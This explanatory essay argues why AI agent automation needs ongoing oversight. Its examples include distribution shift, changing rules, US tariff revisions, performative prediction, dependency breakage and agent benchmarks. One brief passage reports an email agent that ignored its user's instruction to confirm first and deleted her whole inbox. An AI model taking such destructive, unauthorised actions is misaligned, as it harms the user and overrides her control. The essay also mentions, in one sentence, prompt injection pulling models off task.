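# Why AI automation cannot simply be set up and left: changing tasks, changing surroundings and new edge cases

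## What does it take for an AI automation to run unattended?

Automation means using machines or software to do a task with little human involvement while the work goes on. A thermostat is an automation, and so is a payroll program that runs on the last day of each month. Both follow fixed steps, so they can only do work that somebody can spell out in advance. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, have extended automation to work that used to need a person to read something and decide what to do about it. Companies often use these models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, a database or another program.

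Set-and-forget automation is a system that its owners expect to keep doing its task correctly after people stop checking and changing it. An agent that works unwatched for eight hours overnight is not set-and-forget if it still depends on someone to read its results every morning and rewrite its instructions every few weeks.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes early users who checked logs and reviewed outputs so that they could step in before something went wrong. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents do well on simple, low-stakes tasks, but that for most business processes the work of making them reliable often outweighs the benefit. This evidence comes from interviews in February 2026, not measurements, and models have improved since. The interviews also mostly concern mistakes on tasks as they are now. A better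 model may well make fewer of those mistakes, but it does not by itself help when instructions become outdated.

### An invoice agent

Take an invented company that hands its incoming invoices, 1,000 a week, to an agent. All figures about this company are illustrative. The agent has four parts:

- a model, which the company rents from an AI provider and reaches over the internet;
- a prompt, the text that goes to the model with every invoice and describes the job;
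- tools, with which the agent opens the mailbox, looks up purchase orders (the company's own records of what it ordered and at what price) and creates payments in the accounting program;
- written rules, a few pages long, for example that an invoice of up to $5,000 needs no manager's approval if it matches a purchase order.

The agent pays each invoice, rejects it or refers it to a person. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar working agent, which is open source and has nine stages: it classifies the document, extracts the data, runs four rounds of checks, converts the line items to standard categories, issues a decision and writes an audit log.

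At launch, the hypothetical agent mishandles 2% of invoices, or 20 a week. An invoice is mishandled if the result isn't what the company actually needs, such as when the agent makes a payment it shouldn't have or returns a valid invoice to the supplier. The company can tolerate 20 of these errors a week, and the person who built the agent moves on to another project.

But the 2% was measured on particular invoices in a particular month. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world dynamics, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They want operators to monitor, among other things, whether a system *continues* to work as intended after release. Omran and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "static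 agent dilemma", in which the business around the agent changes after deployment but the agent's behaviour does not.

### What the design takes for granted

The invoice agent's design contains assumptions of at least five kinds, none of them careless.

An automation may depend on an assumption about its inputs, such as that every invoice arrives as a PDF covering a single purchase order. Weeks of successful testing can make such an assumption look safer than it is. Goldman describes an email agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, that behaved well for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction and deleted everything, though she had told it to ask for confirmation first.

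The interfaces of the software the agent uses must also stay the same. The agent can create payments only as long as the accounting program accepts the supplier number and the amount in the same fields as at launch. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks for tool-using agents keep tools and data formats fixed, while real software gains functions, changes its interfaces and drops old features.

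The $5,000 limit is an assumption about rules. The agent also depends on an assumption about purpose, that the company wants valid invoices paid as soon as they pass the checks. This assumption is easier to miss because it isn't in the written rules. If cash runs short, the finance director may prefer to hold each payment until its due date, in which case paying early costs the company money.

Finally, the company assumes that the model it tested is the model it is still using. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate rules with exceptions, documents changes to a model that kept the same name, with no announcement from its provider. A regulator who certifies a system therefore has no easy way of knowing whether the same system is running the next day.

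*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which deals with software engineering by agents, offers a useful way to sort these assumptions. A "requirement gap" separates what people intend from the requirements they state; the invoice agent's assumptions about rules and purpose belong there. A "model gap" separates the environment that developers assumed from the real one, and covers the assumptions about inputs and interfaces. ("Model" in this phrase means a picture of the environment, not a language model, though an unannounced change of language model arguably falls under it too.)

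### Distribution shift

Statistics has an older vocabulary for systems that meet conditions other than those for which somebody built them. Write x for everything the agent receives about one invoice, and y for the right outcome: pay, reject or refer. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often each kind of invoice arrives, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given outcome is correct for an invoice that looks like x. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a team used to build or test a system and the data the system now receives. The rented language model may never have trained on this company's invoices, so the relevant shift for the agent is between the invoices in the launch tests and those it receives now.

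*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, label shift and concept shift by which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 weekly invoices are ordinary and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 50 come from freelancers in varied layouts and it gets 21% of those wrong. That makes 9.5 + 10.5 = 20 errors, which is the 2% error rate at launch. If the company then hires more freelancers and their invoices rise to 150 a week while the total stays at 1,000, the agent makes 8.5 + 31.5 = 40 errors. The error rate doubles even though the rules and the agent's accuracy on each type of invoice have stayed the same.

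Label shift, which Damke and Hüllermeier call prior probability shift, needs the other way of splitting the same distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

This time p(y), the frequency of each right outcome, changes, while p(x|y), the look of the invoices that belong to each outcome, stays the same. Fraud is the natural example. Suppose that half of all fraudulent invoices name a new bank account, and that 1% of genuine ones do. When 1% of invoices are fraudulent, the probability that an invoice with a new account is a fraud is

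(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 34%.

If a gang starts targeting the company and fraud rises to 3% of invoices, the same calculation gives about 61%. The forgeries look the same as before, but an agent that treats a new account as probably genuine will now be wrong about most of these invoices, when it used to be right about most of them.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same, so the right answer for the same input has changed. Suppose the company lowers the limit for payment without a manager's approval from $5,000 to $3,000, and nobody updates the agent. If 60 invoices a week fall between the two amounts, and the agent used to handle all 60 correctly, its weekly errors go from 20 to 80. The incoming invoices look the same as they did the week before. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates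 what students know, describes concept shift, which it calls concept drift, as perhaps the hardest of these changes to adapt to, because p(y|x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. The invoice agent has the same problem, because its written rules are the company's attempt to state p(y|x) in words.

Real changes are seldom this clean. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) notes that critics have found the assumption of covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, too narrow for common tasks, and he analyses a type of shift that comprises both. Even the distinction between covariate shift and label shift is subtle, and Damke and Hüllermeier attribute most of it to the causal assumptions one makes. The contents of a freelancer's invoice determine the right outcome, whereas a forger's intention comes first and shapes the document. A single quarter might bring more freelancers,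 more fraud and a new approval limit, and the weekly error rate alone would not show which of them caused the errors.

### The rule gap, with and without a clock

An agent works from rules in ordinary language, so a definition in terms of rules is useful alongside one in terms of data. The written rules are what the company told the agent to do, and the required rules are what the company needs or the law requires. The rule gap is the set of pairs of a situation and an action on which the written and required rules disagree.

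The definition comes from Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, who treat each set of rules as a function that takes a situation s and an action a and returns "permit" or "deny". With W for the written rules and R for the required ones:

Gap = { (s, a) : W(s, a) ≠ R(s, a) }

An agent can therefore fail in two ways. It can break the written rules, which is an execution failure, or it can follow them and still do the wrong thing because they don't capture the right action for that situation. A more capable model should produce fewer execution failures, but greater capability doesn't correct the rules. An agent that follows them more faithfully will make the second kind of error more consistently, unless it notices that something looks odd and asks.

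Choi and colleagues hold the required rules fixed, so their gap can in principle close as the agent's understanding improves. Putting a date on both sets of rules is a step added here, and not part of their definition:

Gap(t) = { (s, a) : W(s, a, t) ≠ R(s, a, t) }

If nobody touches the agent, W at any later date is the same as W at launch. R is under no such restriction. Some entries for the invoice agent might look like this:

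| Situation and action | Written rules, never updated | Required rules at launch | Required rules a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay an $800 invoice that matches its purchase order | permit | permit | permit |
| Pay a $4,000 invoice that matches its purchase order, without a manager's approval | permit | permit | deny |
| Pay out the amount on an $800 credit note that matches a purchase order | permit | deny | deny |

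The credit note, which a supplier issues to give money back, was in the gap from the start because whoever wrote the rules was thinking of invoices. The $4,000 invoice fell into the gap on the day the limit dropped, though the agent itself hadn't changed.

The rules return only "permit" or "deny", so each time the required answer for a pair reverses, that pair either enters the gap or leaves it. A company could by luck change its requirements towards what its agent already does, which would narrow the gap. But careful work before launch leaves the gap small, so most of the pairs that could reverse lie outside it, and most reversals will widen it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* makes a similar point when it describes stated requirements as a partial snapshot of an intention that evolves as people learn.

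*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents by changing the rules partway through a run. In the first batch of cases after the change, the six models that had been scoring above the floor lost an average of 26.9 percentage points of accuracy. Over the final two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change. A test run compresses change into a short period, so these figures don't predict how much accuracy an agent would lose over a year in an accounts department. But these agents didn't fully recover even though they could probe their surroundings again after the change, and an invoice agent with a fixed prompt and no feedback has less information to help it adapt.

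### Task drift, domain change and edge cases

Task drift is a change over time in what counts as doing the task correctly. In the notation above it changes R, and in the data it appears as concept shift. The new approval limit and the finance director's decision to hold payments until they fall due are both examples. Security researchers use the term differently. In *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), task drift occurs when instructions that an attacker has planted in outside data pull a model off its user's task. Other work concerns decline within one long run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) examines success over many dependent steps, and *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) examines agents that stray from their original goal.

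Domain change is a change in the agent's inputs or in the people, software or conditions around it. It can do harm even when both sets of rules stay the same, because it changes which situations the agent meets. The number of errors the gap causes in a week is roughly the number of invoices multiplied by the probability that the situation and the agent's action fall inside Gap(t). Domain change can alter this probability, for example through covariate shift or label shift, while task drift changes Gap(t) itself. A change in the accounting program or the model can also cause more execution failures, which are unrelated to the gap.

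An edge case is a rare or unforeseen case that the agent's design or tests did not cover. The written rules may still handle it correctly. For example, they may give the right answer for an invoice that a supplier sends under a new name after a merger, but nobody has a reason to check until such an invoice arrives. The 2% error rate measured at launch contains almost no information about edge cases. If the company received one credit note a month at launch, a test on a few hundred invoices could easily have contained none. If a large supplier then starts to settle returns by credit note and 30 arrive each week, the agent wrongly pays out on all 30. Its weekly errors rise from about 20 to about 50, even though its rules have not changed.

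## Why do tasks and their rules change after deployment?

In the invoice example, the new approval limit, the extra freelancers and the fraud gang all came from outside the agent. Such changes have four main causes: outside bodies change their rules, the organisation changes its own rules or aims, the automation starts serving different people, and people adjust their behaviour to the automation.

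Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system with Laszlo Belady, argued in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) that a program's need for change depends on what makes it correct. What he called S-programs are correct if they satisfy a fixed specification. One example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, since nothing that happens in the world can make its answers wrong. P-programs, such as those for chess and weather forecasting, address problems that people can state precisely but solve only approximately. E-programs carry out a human activity, such as running a payroll, and are embedded in it. People judge them by whether they suit the work, and the work itself changes once the program is there. A program that pays invoices is clearly an E-program.

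Lehman's law of continuing change holds that an E-program in use must keep adapting or become less and less satisfactory. The evidence comes mostly from the release histories of OS/360 and, later, other commercial and open-source systems, in which people kept changing their software for as long as they used it. Researchers have disputed some of Lehman's other laws more than this one. Godfrey and Tu found in *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000) that the Linux kernel's growth was speeding up, although Lehman's work suggested that growing complexity should slow it down. That finding is still consistent with the law of continuing change.

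The law of continuing change has a different weakness, because release histories show that people changed a program but not whether the world forced them to. Many releases add features simply because somebody wanted them. Long release histories also exist only for programs that somebody chose to maintain. To test the other half of the law, that unchanged programs become less satisfactory, researchers would need to follow unmaintained programs and survey their users repeatedly. It is best to treat the law as a well-supported generalisation that doesn't specify the rate of change, which varies enormously between tasks.

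### Rules that other people write

An agent that classifies imported goods, for example, might read a product description and return a ten-digit code from the Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States. Importers use the code to work out the duty they owe. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) publishes the schedule and numbers each year's revisions, so they are easy to count.

The US Harmonized Tariff Schedule went through 51 revisions in less than 21 months, from January 2025 to September 15, 2026, or about one every 12 days. The 2024 schedule had ended with Revision 10, according to International Trade Today's *ITC Posts 2025 Harmonized Tariff Schedule; Changes Took Effect Jan. 1* (2025). The numbering for 2025 began with USITC's *2025 Harmonized Tariff Schedule, Revision 1* (2025), and USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule (HTS) Archive* lists Revision 32 on December 5 of that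 year. Another 19 revisions followed in 2026, four of them in the two weeks from July 21 to August 3. Only two of those 19 consisted entirely of routine recoding by a standing committee. Most of the others put into effect presidential proclamations, trade agreements or the results of trade investigations.

USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026) lists the changes made in Revision 11, a routine revision of July 1, 2026. Unsweetened cocoa powder used to have a single code, 1805.00.0000. It now has two, 1805.00.0010 for certified organic powder and 1805.00.0090 for the rest. An agent that still returns the old code is wrong about every shipment of cocoa powder. Giving it the new list may not be enough, because it now has to check whether the powder is certified organic, and nobody may have told it to do that. The committee also renumbered food preparations under 2106.90.9995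 as 2106.90.9991 just to make room for new lines, so the correct code changed even though the product and its category did not.

These errors are easy to notice because filing software that checks codes against the current schedule can reject any that no longer exist. A change in duty is harder to catch because the code stays valid. Mondaq's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed On 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026) describes duties that took effect on July 24, 2026, with four different rules depending on origin. If a product has a standard duty of 4% and is on none of the exemption lists, the total duty is now 14% when it comes from India, because a new 10% is added to the standard duty. The total is 10% from Germany, 12.5% from Japan and 16.5% from Vietnam. An agent that only adds a surcharge to the standard rate therefore needs a new formula as well as new numbers.

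Updating promptly would not have fully protected the importer, because the duties took effect five days before USITC published them in Revision 13. Working ahead from the government's proposal would not have been safe either, since the final decision moved more countries to the lower rate, limited the total duty for some of them and added several hundred exemptions.

Sometimes the right answer for a past date changes later. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) exempts certain Chinese goods from extra duties and uses ten-digit codes to help define each exemption (Federal Register, 2025). When the July recoding replaced some of those codes, four exemptions still referred to the old ones. USTR's *Notice of Conforming Amendments to Product Exclusions* (2026) corrected them on September 2, effective July 1. During the nine weeks between those dates, an agent that matched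 codes to exemptions could have found no match for these goods and reported that the extra duty applied. Anyone who checked that answer against the published text in July would have marked it correct.

The published rules can also contain mistakes. In April 2026 the government added a duty-free code because tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper had been applied to goods that contained none of these metals. Diaz Trade Law's *Department Of Commerce Issues New Duty-Free Code For 232 Tariffs* (2026) notes that this correction, too, applied retroactively, from April 6.

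The size of an update is a poor guide to how much attention an operator should give it. The US customs agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), issues the schedule's changes as data files for importers' software. Its file of January 30, 2026, held 5,405 tariff records (CBP, 2026) and dealt with statistical codes and fees on cotton. CBP's *Harmonized System Update (HSU) 2605* (2026), issued on February 23, held only 169, but it ended one set of emergency tariffs and brought in a temporary surcharge on imports.

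US tariffs in these two years are an extreme case, and tax or employment rules can't be assumed to change at the same pace. A law-firm column, National Law Review's *Tariff-ied! This Week in International Trade*, counts 48 major changes to tariff rates under the current administration, probably more than in the preceding century. But even in 2024, a calmer year, the tariff schedule went through ten revisions, and an importer with an unattended agent would have had to check whether each one mattered.

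### Rules and aims inside the organisation

A company's own rules usually have no public archive and often no revision number. For example, a finance director might mention in a meeting that payments should wait until they fall due. A manager passes this on, and within a week or so the accounts staff work differently. The AI agent that handles invoices will keep following the old rule if nobody remembers that it is also in the agent's prompt.

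Even when someone does remember, the change has to go through several steps before it reaches the agent. According to Omran and colleagues, a business expert usually explains the problem informally, an engineer interprets the explanation, changes the prompt or code and releases the new version, and the expert checks the result. They call this process slow and lossy. Suppose the finance director wants to hold payments until the due date except where a supplier offers a discount for paying early. If the engineer hears only the first half, the update will correct the timing of payments without a discount but make the agent lose discounts it used to collect.

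Changes of aim are harder to communicate than changes of rule. The company can replace $5,000 with $3,000 in one sentence, but a decision to prioritize cash over speed affects many cases that no written rule covers. For example, should the agent still pay early when a small supplier is close to bankruptcy? An employee who knows why the aim changed can make a reasonable guess or ask.

The automation may itself change what the company wants from it. If the company bought the agent because suppliers were complaining about late payment, the complaints stop once the agent pays them within an hour. Managers may then start to worry that cash leaves the account three weeks sooner than before. Lehman expected this of E-programs, because people who use one learn what else they would like from it. A successful launch is therefore no evidence that the task will stay the same, and it may even make a change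 more likely.

### When the population changes

The third cause is a change in the people or cases the automation handles, while everyone's rules stay the same. For example, the University of Michigan Hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical record software, to alert staff to patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because it was producing too many false alerts. In their 2021 letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues attribute the false alerts to the change in patients that came with the Covid-19 pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

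As a hypothetical example, suppose that before the pandemic 100 patients a week have a fever and the other signs that trigger the alert, and 30 of them have sepsis. The pandemic then brings in 200 more patients a week with the same recorded signs, of whom only 10 have sepsis. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 30% to about 13% (40 of 300), and false alerts rise from 70 a week to 260. Staff who see that many false alerts may well begin to ignore the real ones.

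The medical definition of sepsis is the same throughout this example, but the probability of sepsis given the model's inputs has fallen by more than half, so the change looks like a concept shift in the data. If the records had also contained a reliable Covid-19 test result, the same events could have appeared as a covariate shift, with more patients testing positive but the probability of sepsis unchanged for any given combination of signs and test result. A population change therefore does the most damage when the new people differ from the old ones in a way the system does not record. In early 2020, adding test results would not have fixed the model, because its developers had no records of past Covid-19 patients to train it on.

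This is one hospital's experience, and much else changed in hospitals that spring, so we can't infer from it how often alerts fail in this way. The hospital's committee responsible for AI systems decided to stop using the model, which would have kept issuing alerts if no one had been overseeing it.

### When people respond to the automation

Most of the changes described so far would have happened without the automation, but the fourth cause is people changing their behaviour in response to it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a public epidemic forecast, which may lead to measures that keep the epidemic small.

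Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model. Deployment can therefore change both how often each kind of input occurs and the right answer for a given input, the two factors in the earlier account of distribution shift. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the framework includes strategic classification, in which people change what they submit to get a better decision.

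Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model θ does on a piece of data z. A natural response to changed data is to retrain:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_now)

But deploying θ_next changes the data again. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model.

The invoice company's approval limit can serve as a model with a single parameter. (The figures are again illustrative.) Invoices above the limit θ go to a manager, and the limit at launch is $5,000. A few suppliers pad their bills. They learn from experience which amounts go through without questions, and soon their padded invoices average $5,000, so that roughly half of them stay under the limit. Each month an auditor finds last month's padded invoices, and the company sets the new limit $500 below their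 average amount. This is the limit that minimises the average of

ℓ(z; θ) = (θ − (z − 500))²

where z is the amount of a padded invoice. The suppliers then notice the new limit and respond. Let ε be the number of dollars by which they lower their average when the limit falls by one dollar.

| Limit set in | Suppliers follow halfway (ε = 0.5) | Suppliers follow fully (ε = 1) | Suppliers overshoot (ε = 1.2) |
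| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Month 1 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Month 2 | $4,250 | $4,000 | $3,900 |
| Month 3 | $4,125 | $3,500 | $3,180 |
| Month 4 | $4,063 | $3,000 | $2,316 |
| Long run | settles at $4,000 | keeps falling | falls faster and faster |

If the suppliers lower their padded invoices by half of each cut in the limit, each cut is half the size of the one before. The limit settles at $4,000 while padded invoices average $4,500, so the manager sees most of them. If the suppliers lower their padded invoices by the full amount of each cut, the limit drops by $500 every month, and after ten months the manager has to approve every invoice the company receives.

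The general result has the same shape. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets it out, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if three conditions hold:

- the loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ around a single best value of θ;
- the loss is β-jointly smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data;
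- the data respond weakly enough to the model, with ε < γ/β, where ε is the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in θ.

For the squared loss in the example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may still settle down in a particular case, but this is not guaranteed.

Retraining can settle on a stable limit that isn't the best one overall. A stable limit is the best for the invoices that now arrive, but the best limit overall also accounts for how suppliers would react to a change. In the example, the two limits are the same. They differ once the loss also includes the manager's time, because retraining ignores that a higher limit would draw padded invoices up towards it, where they are easier to catch for the same amount of checking.

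Some recent work drops the requirement that people respond only weakly, by drawing the model at random from a fixed mixture each time. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result of this kind that puts no restriction on how the data depend on the model. Stability here means that no single model would have done better on the pooled data that the mixture produces. This guarantee is less useful to an accounts department, which would have to explain to its suppliers why the limit keeps changing. The same paper notes that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data, and *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* warns that deploying too eagerly can shift the data so much that it hampers convergence.

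Perdomo and colleagues show that a performatively stable model doesn't need retraining, but their argument assumes that D(·) is fixed, meaning that people always respond to the same model in the same way. If the suppliers start to share tips, or new suppliers arrive, D(·) changes and the old stable point may no longer be stable. If the company never changes the limit, it avoids having to adjust it every month, but padded invoices stay at around $5,000 and roughly half of them go through unseen.

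### Tasks whose rules hardly move

This does not apply equally to every task, and part of the tariff schedule is a counterexample. The first six digits of each code come from the Harmonized System, an international classification that the World Customs Organization maintains. The current edition dates from 2022 and the next takes effect in January 2028. The organisation published the changes about two years ahead. There are 299 sets of changes, and Omnitrans' *WCO publishes official Harmonized System changes to take effect in January 2028* reports that they delete 172 subheadings and create 428, for a new total of 5,852. In the United States, USITC was already asking for comments on its 2028 schedule in April 2026, according to MLex's *USITC requests public input on 2028 tariff code report adding major revisions* (2026).

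An agent that returned only the six-digit code could have kept its list of codes through all 51 US revisions. One that returned ten digits and a duty rate for the same goods would have needed checking after each revision, because a government can change a duty rate within days, whereas changing a six-digit code takes international agreement and years of notice.

Other tasks are stable because their specification is complete. International bank account numbers contain check digits. To test an account number, a program moves the first four characters to the end, converts the letters to numbers and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. The answer doesn't depend on the company's current goals or its suppliers. A forger who learns the rule can make up a number that passes, but the rule still works correctly because it tests only whether the check digits match the rest of the number.

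Before it pays, the invoice agent also has to determine whether the account belongs to the supplier named on the invoice. Suppliers change banks and merge, and forgers have an incentive to find out how the company checks. An S-program, in Lehman's sense, can answer the first question but not this one.

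## What breaks when the surrounding software or the model changes?

The rules for paying an invoice can stay the same for years while the software that makes the payment changes several times. The invoice agent uses a mailbox, a purchase-order database, an accounting program and a rented model. Their suppliers release new versions for reasons unrelated to this company's invoices.

### How long until something breaks

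A dependency is any software or service that the agent needs and its owner does not control. A change to a dependency is breaking if the agent's existing way of using it no longer gives the right result. Suppose that breaking changes to dependency i arrive at random, at an average rate of λi a year. The chance of none by time t is then exp(−λi t). If the dependencies break independently of one another, these chances multiply:

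P(no break by time t) = exp(−λ1 t) × exp(−λ2 t) × … = exp(−t Σλi)

The chance of getting through a given period without a break depends only on the sum of the rates. If an agent has 20 dependencies and each breaks once in five years on average, every λi is 0.2 and the sum is 4 a year. The chance of a whole year without a break is then exp(−4), or 1.8%. Setting the formula equal to one half gives the median time to the first break, which is (ln 2)/4 years, or about 63 days.

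| Dependencies, each breaking once in five years | Median time to first break | Chance of a year without a break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 82% |
| 5 | 253 days | 37% |
| 20 | 63 days | 1.8% |
| 50 | 25 days | 0.005% |

The five-year figure is illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. For a 90% chance of a year without a break, each of the 20 dependencies could break only about once every 190 years. Halving the number of dependencies helps as much as halving the rate at which each one breaks, and the agent's owner usually has more control over how many there are.

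Real dependencies don't break independently, though. Suppose the 20 dependencies come from four suppliers, and about every five years each supplier overhauls all five of its products at once, breaking all five dependencies. Breaks then happen on average 0.8 times a year. The chance of a year without one rises to 45%, and the median wait for the next rises to about 316 days. An average of four dependencies still break each year, but they break five at a time, so the owner has longer periods without trouble and then much of the agent fails at once. Ten months without trouble are therefore weak evidence that an automation can run unattended.

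One break can also cause another. If the mail provider drops an old sign-in method, the agent may need a newer mail library, which may not work with the rest of its code. These follow-on breaks don't change the time to the first break, but they add more breaks after it. Whether breaks come at random or on a schedule makes much less difference. If each of the 20 dependencies broke exactly once in five years, on randomly scattered dates, the chance of a year without a break would be 0.8^20, or 1.2%.

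The formula counts breaks but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. If the accounting program renames a field and rejects every payment, work stops and someone notices the same day. Suppose instead that the program starts reading dates as day/month instead of month/day. The agent enters 3/4 for an invoice due on March 4, the program accepts it, and the supplier gets paid on April 3. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that raises no error.

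### Finding out what an agent relies on

An owner who watches every version number, web address and setting in the agent's instructions to try to catch such changes will be watching many that don't matter. The invoice agent's instructions might contain the address where it sends payments and a link to a tax guide that somebody added as background reading. If both addresses change, only the change to the payment address stops the agent from working.

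Fan and Tian's group built a tool around this distinction and tested it on agent skills. A skill, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define it, is a reusable procedure together with a condition for when it applies, a condition for when it is finished, and an interface through which an agent can call it. "Create a payment in the accounting program" could be one. The definition has no separate part for the outside facts that the procedure takes for granted. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, try to recover those facts from the skill's text. Their tool, SkillGuard, works in four steps:

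1. It searches the text for 15 families of patterns, such as web addresses, version numbers and command options.
2. A language model turns these mentions, and any assumptions that the text only implies, into records. Each record holds a type, a value, the passage it came from and a label, "operational" if the skill relies on the value and "incidental" if the text merely mentions it.
3. The tool drops the incidental records and compares the rest with a list of known changes or with live sources such as software registries.
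4. If an operational value is out of date, the tool reports it and asks a model to repair that part of the skill.

To test the tool, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs, each with a skill and a possible change. A language model proposed 174 of the changes, which cover eight types: web addresses, version numbers, configuration, moves to a new programming interface, withdrawn features, data formats, sign-in methods and software dependencies. Another 107 are real changes from public registries and change logs. The remaining 599 pairs are controls in which nothing that matters to the skill has changed. In 250 of these, a value changes harmlessly, such as a version number that appears only in a comment.

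Automatic checks that tested every value, whatever its role, had a false alarm rate of 40%, while SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. At a 40% rate, an owner with 50 unaffected skills would get about 20 false alarms and would probably soon stop reading them. The paper doesn't give the sample size for the 40% figure, which makes the comparison less exact.

SkillGuard also misses some changes. It found 76% of the known changes with the best of five language models and only 24% with the worst. With the best model, it found every changed web address and version number in the sample, but only three of five changed data formats. In a separate audit of 200 mentions, the tool recognised only 83% of the values that human annotators considered operational. This helps explain the missed changes, because once the tool mislabels a value as incidental, it never checks that value again.

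A model told only that "the skill is stale" fixed 2 of 20 skills (10%), while a model given SkillGuard's report of the outdated assumption fixed 25 of 32 (78%). But a model given a plain description of the change fixed 12 of 20 (60%), and the difference from 78% isn't statistically significant. The 78% also leaves out changes that SkillGuard didn't detect. It detected and repaired 25 of all 42 changes in the sample, or 60%. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one was gone, which doesn't prove that the skill works. None of the three changes to sign-in methods was successfully repaired, probably because a new sign-in method needs a new procedure rather than a new value.

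Fan and colleagues then ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without giving it a list of changes. They had already found that 22 of the skills contained at least one outdated assumption. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and missed the other ten. It also flagged two skills that had not originally been labelled outdated, and a second look showed that both warnings were correct. Although 22 of 49 is a large share, it doesn't show how quickly skills go out of date, because that depends on how old each skill was.

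Running the skill to see whether it still worked was the most reliable check in these tests, and it caught every change in a simulated comparison. But this requires a complete working environment, which for the invoice agent means either making real payments or using an accurate copy of the accounting program. SkillGuard doesn't need such an environment because it checks only assumptions that it can extract from the skill's text and look up elsewhere. It can't check the finance director's new approval limit, because no public registry lists it.

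### When a website changes its design

Many agents work through websites made for people, where a redesign can move or replace the controls without notice to programmers. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, modelled on different eras of the web. An early design might have the search box at the bottom of the page, while a recent one might hide it behind an icon or show pop-up advertisements. The articles, products and 231 goals stayed the same, so a difference in scores between versions comes from the design.

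One vision-based agent, built on the model Qwen-3 VL 8B, received screenshots with numbered marks on the buttons and links. Its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the oldest design to 21.4% on the fourth. Because the worst score was on the oldest version, these figures are evidence of sensitivity to design rather than a decline over time. The same model did better and varied less when it read the page's HTML code, scoring between 20.4% and 27.8%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that this is because a page's code changes less between eras than its appearance.

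People completed 97.1% of the tasks on each of the six versions. The figures are identical partly because each participant first did each task on one version, then repeated only the failed and harder tasks on all six. The test therefore assumes that people who managed an easy task on one version would manage it on the others. That seems reasonable, and the gap between people and agents is far too large for that assumption to explain.

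Training on one design made things worse. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of a text-reading agent built on Qwen-3 4B.

| Versions used for training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

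After training on version 1, the agent's score fell steadily from 23.0% on that version to 9.7% on version 5. The first row shows that this training raised the score by only one point on version 1 and lowered it by nine on version 5. An agent trained on five versions scored 29.7% on the sixth, which was not in its training data. It also had about five times as much training data, so the variety of versions may not be the only reason it did better.

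Ishmam and Marino offer a theoretical argument for variety. Suppose a developer trains on k versions with M examples from each, and that both the versions and the examples are independent random draws. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on a fresh version ≤ training loss + B√(log(4|Θ|/δ) / (2kM)) + B√(log(4|Θ|/δ) / (2k))

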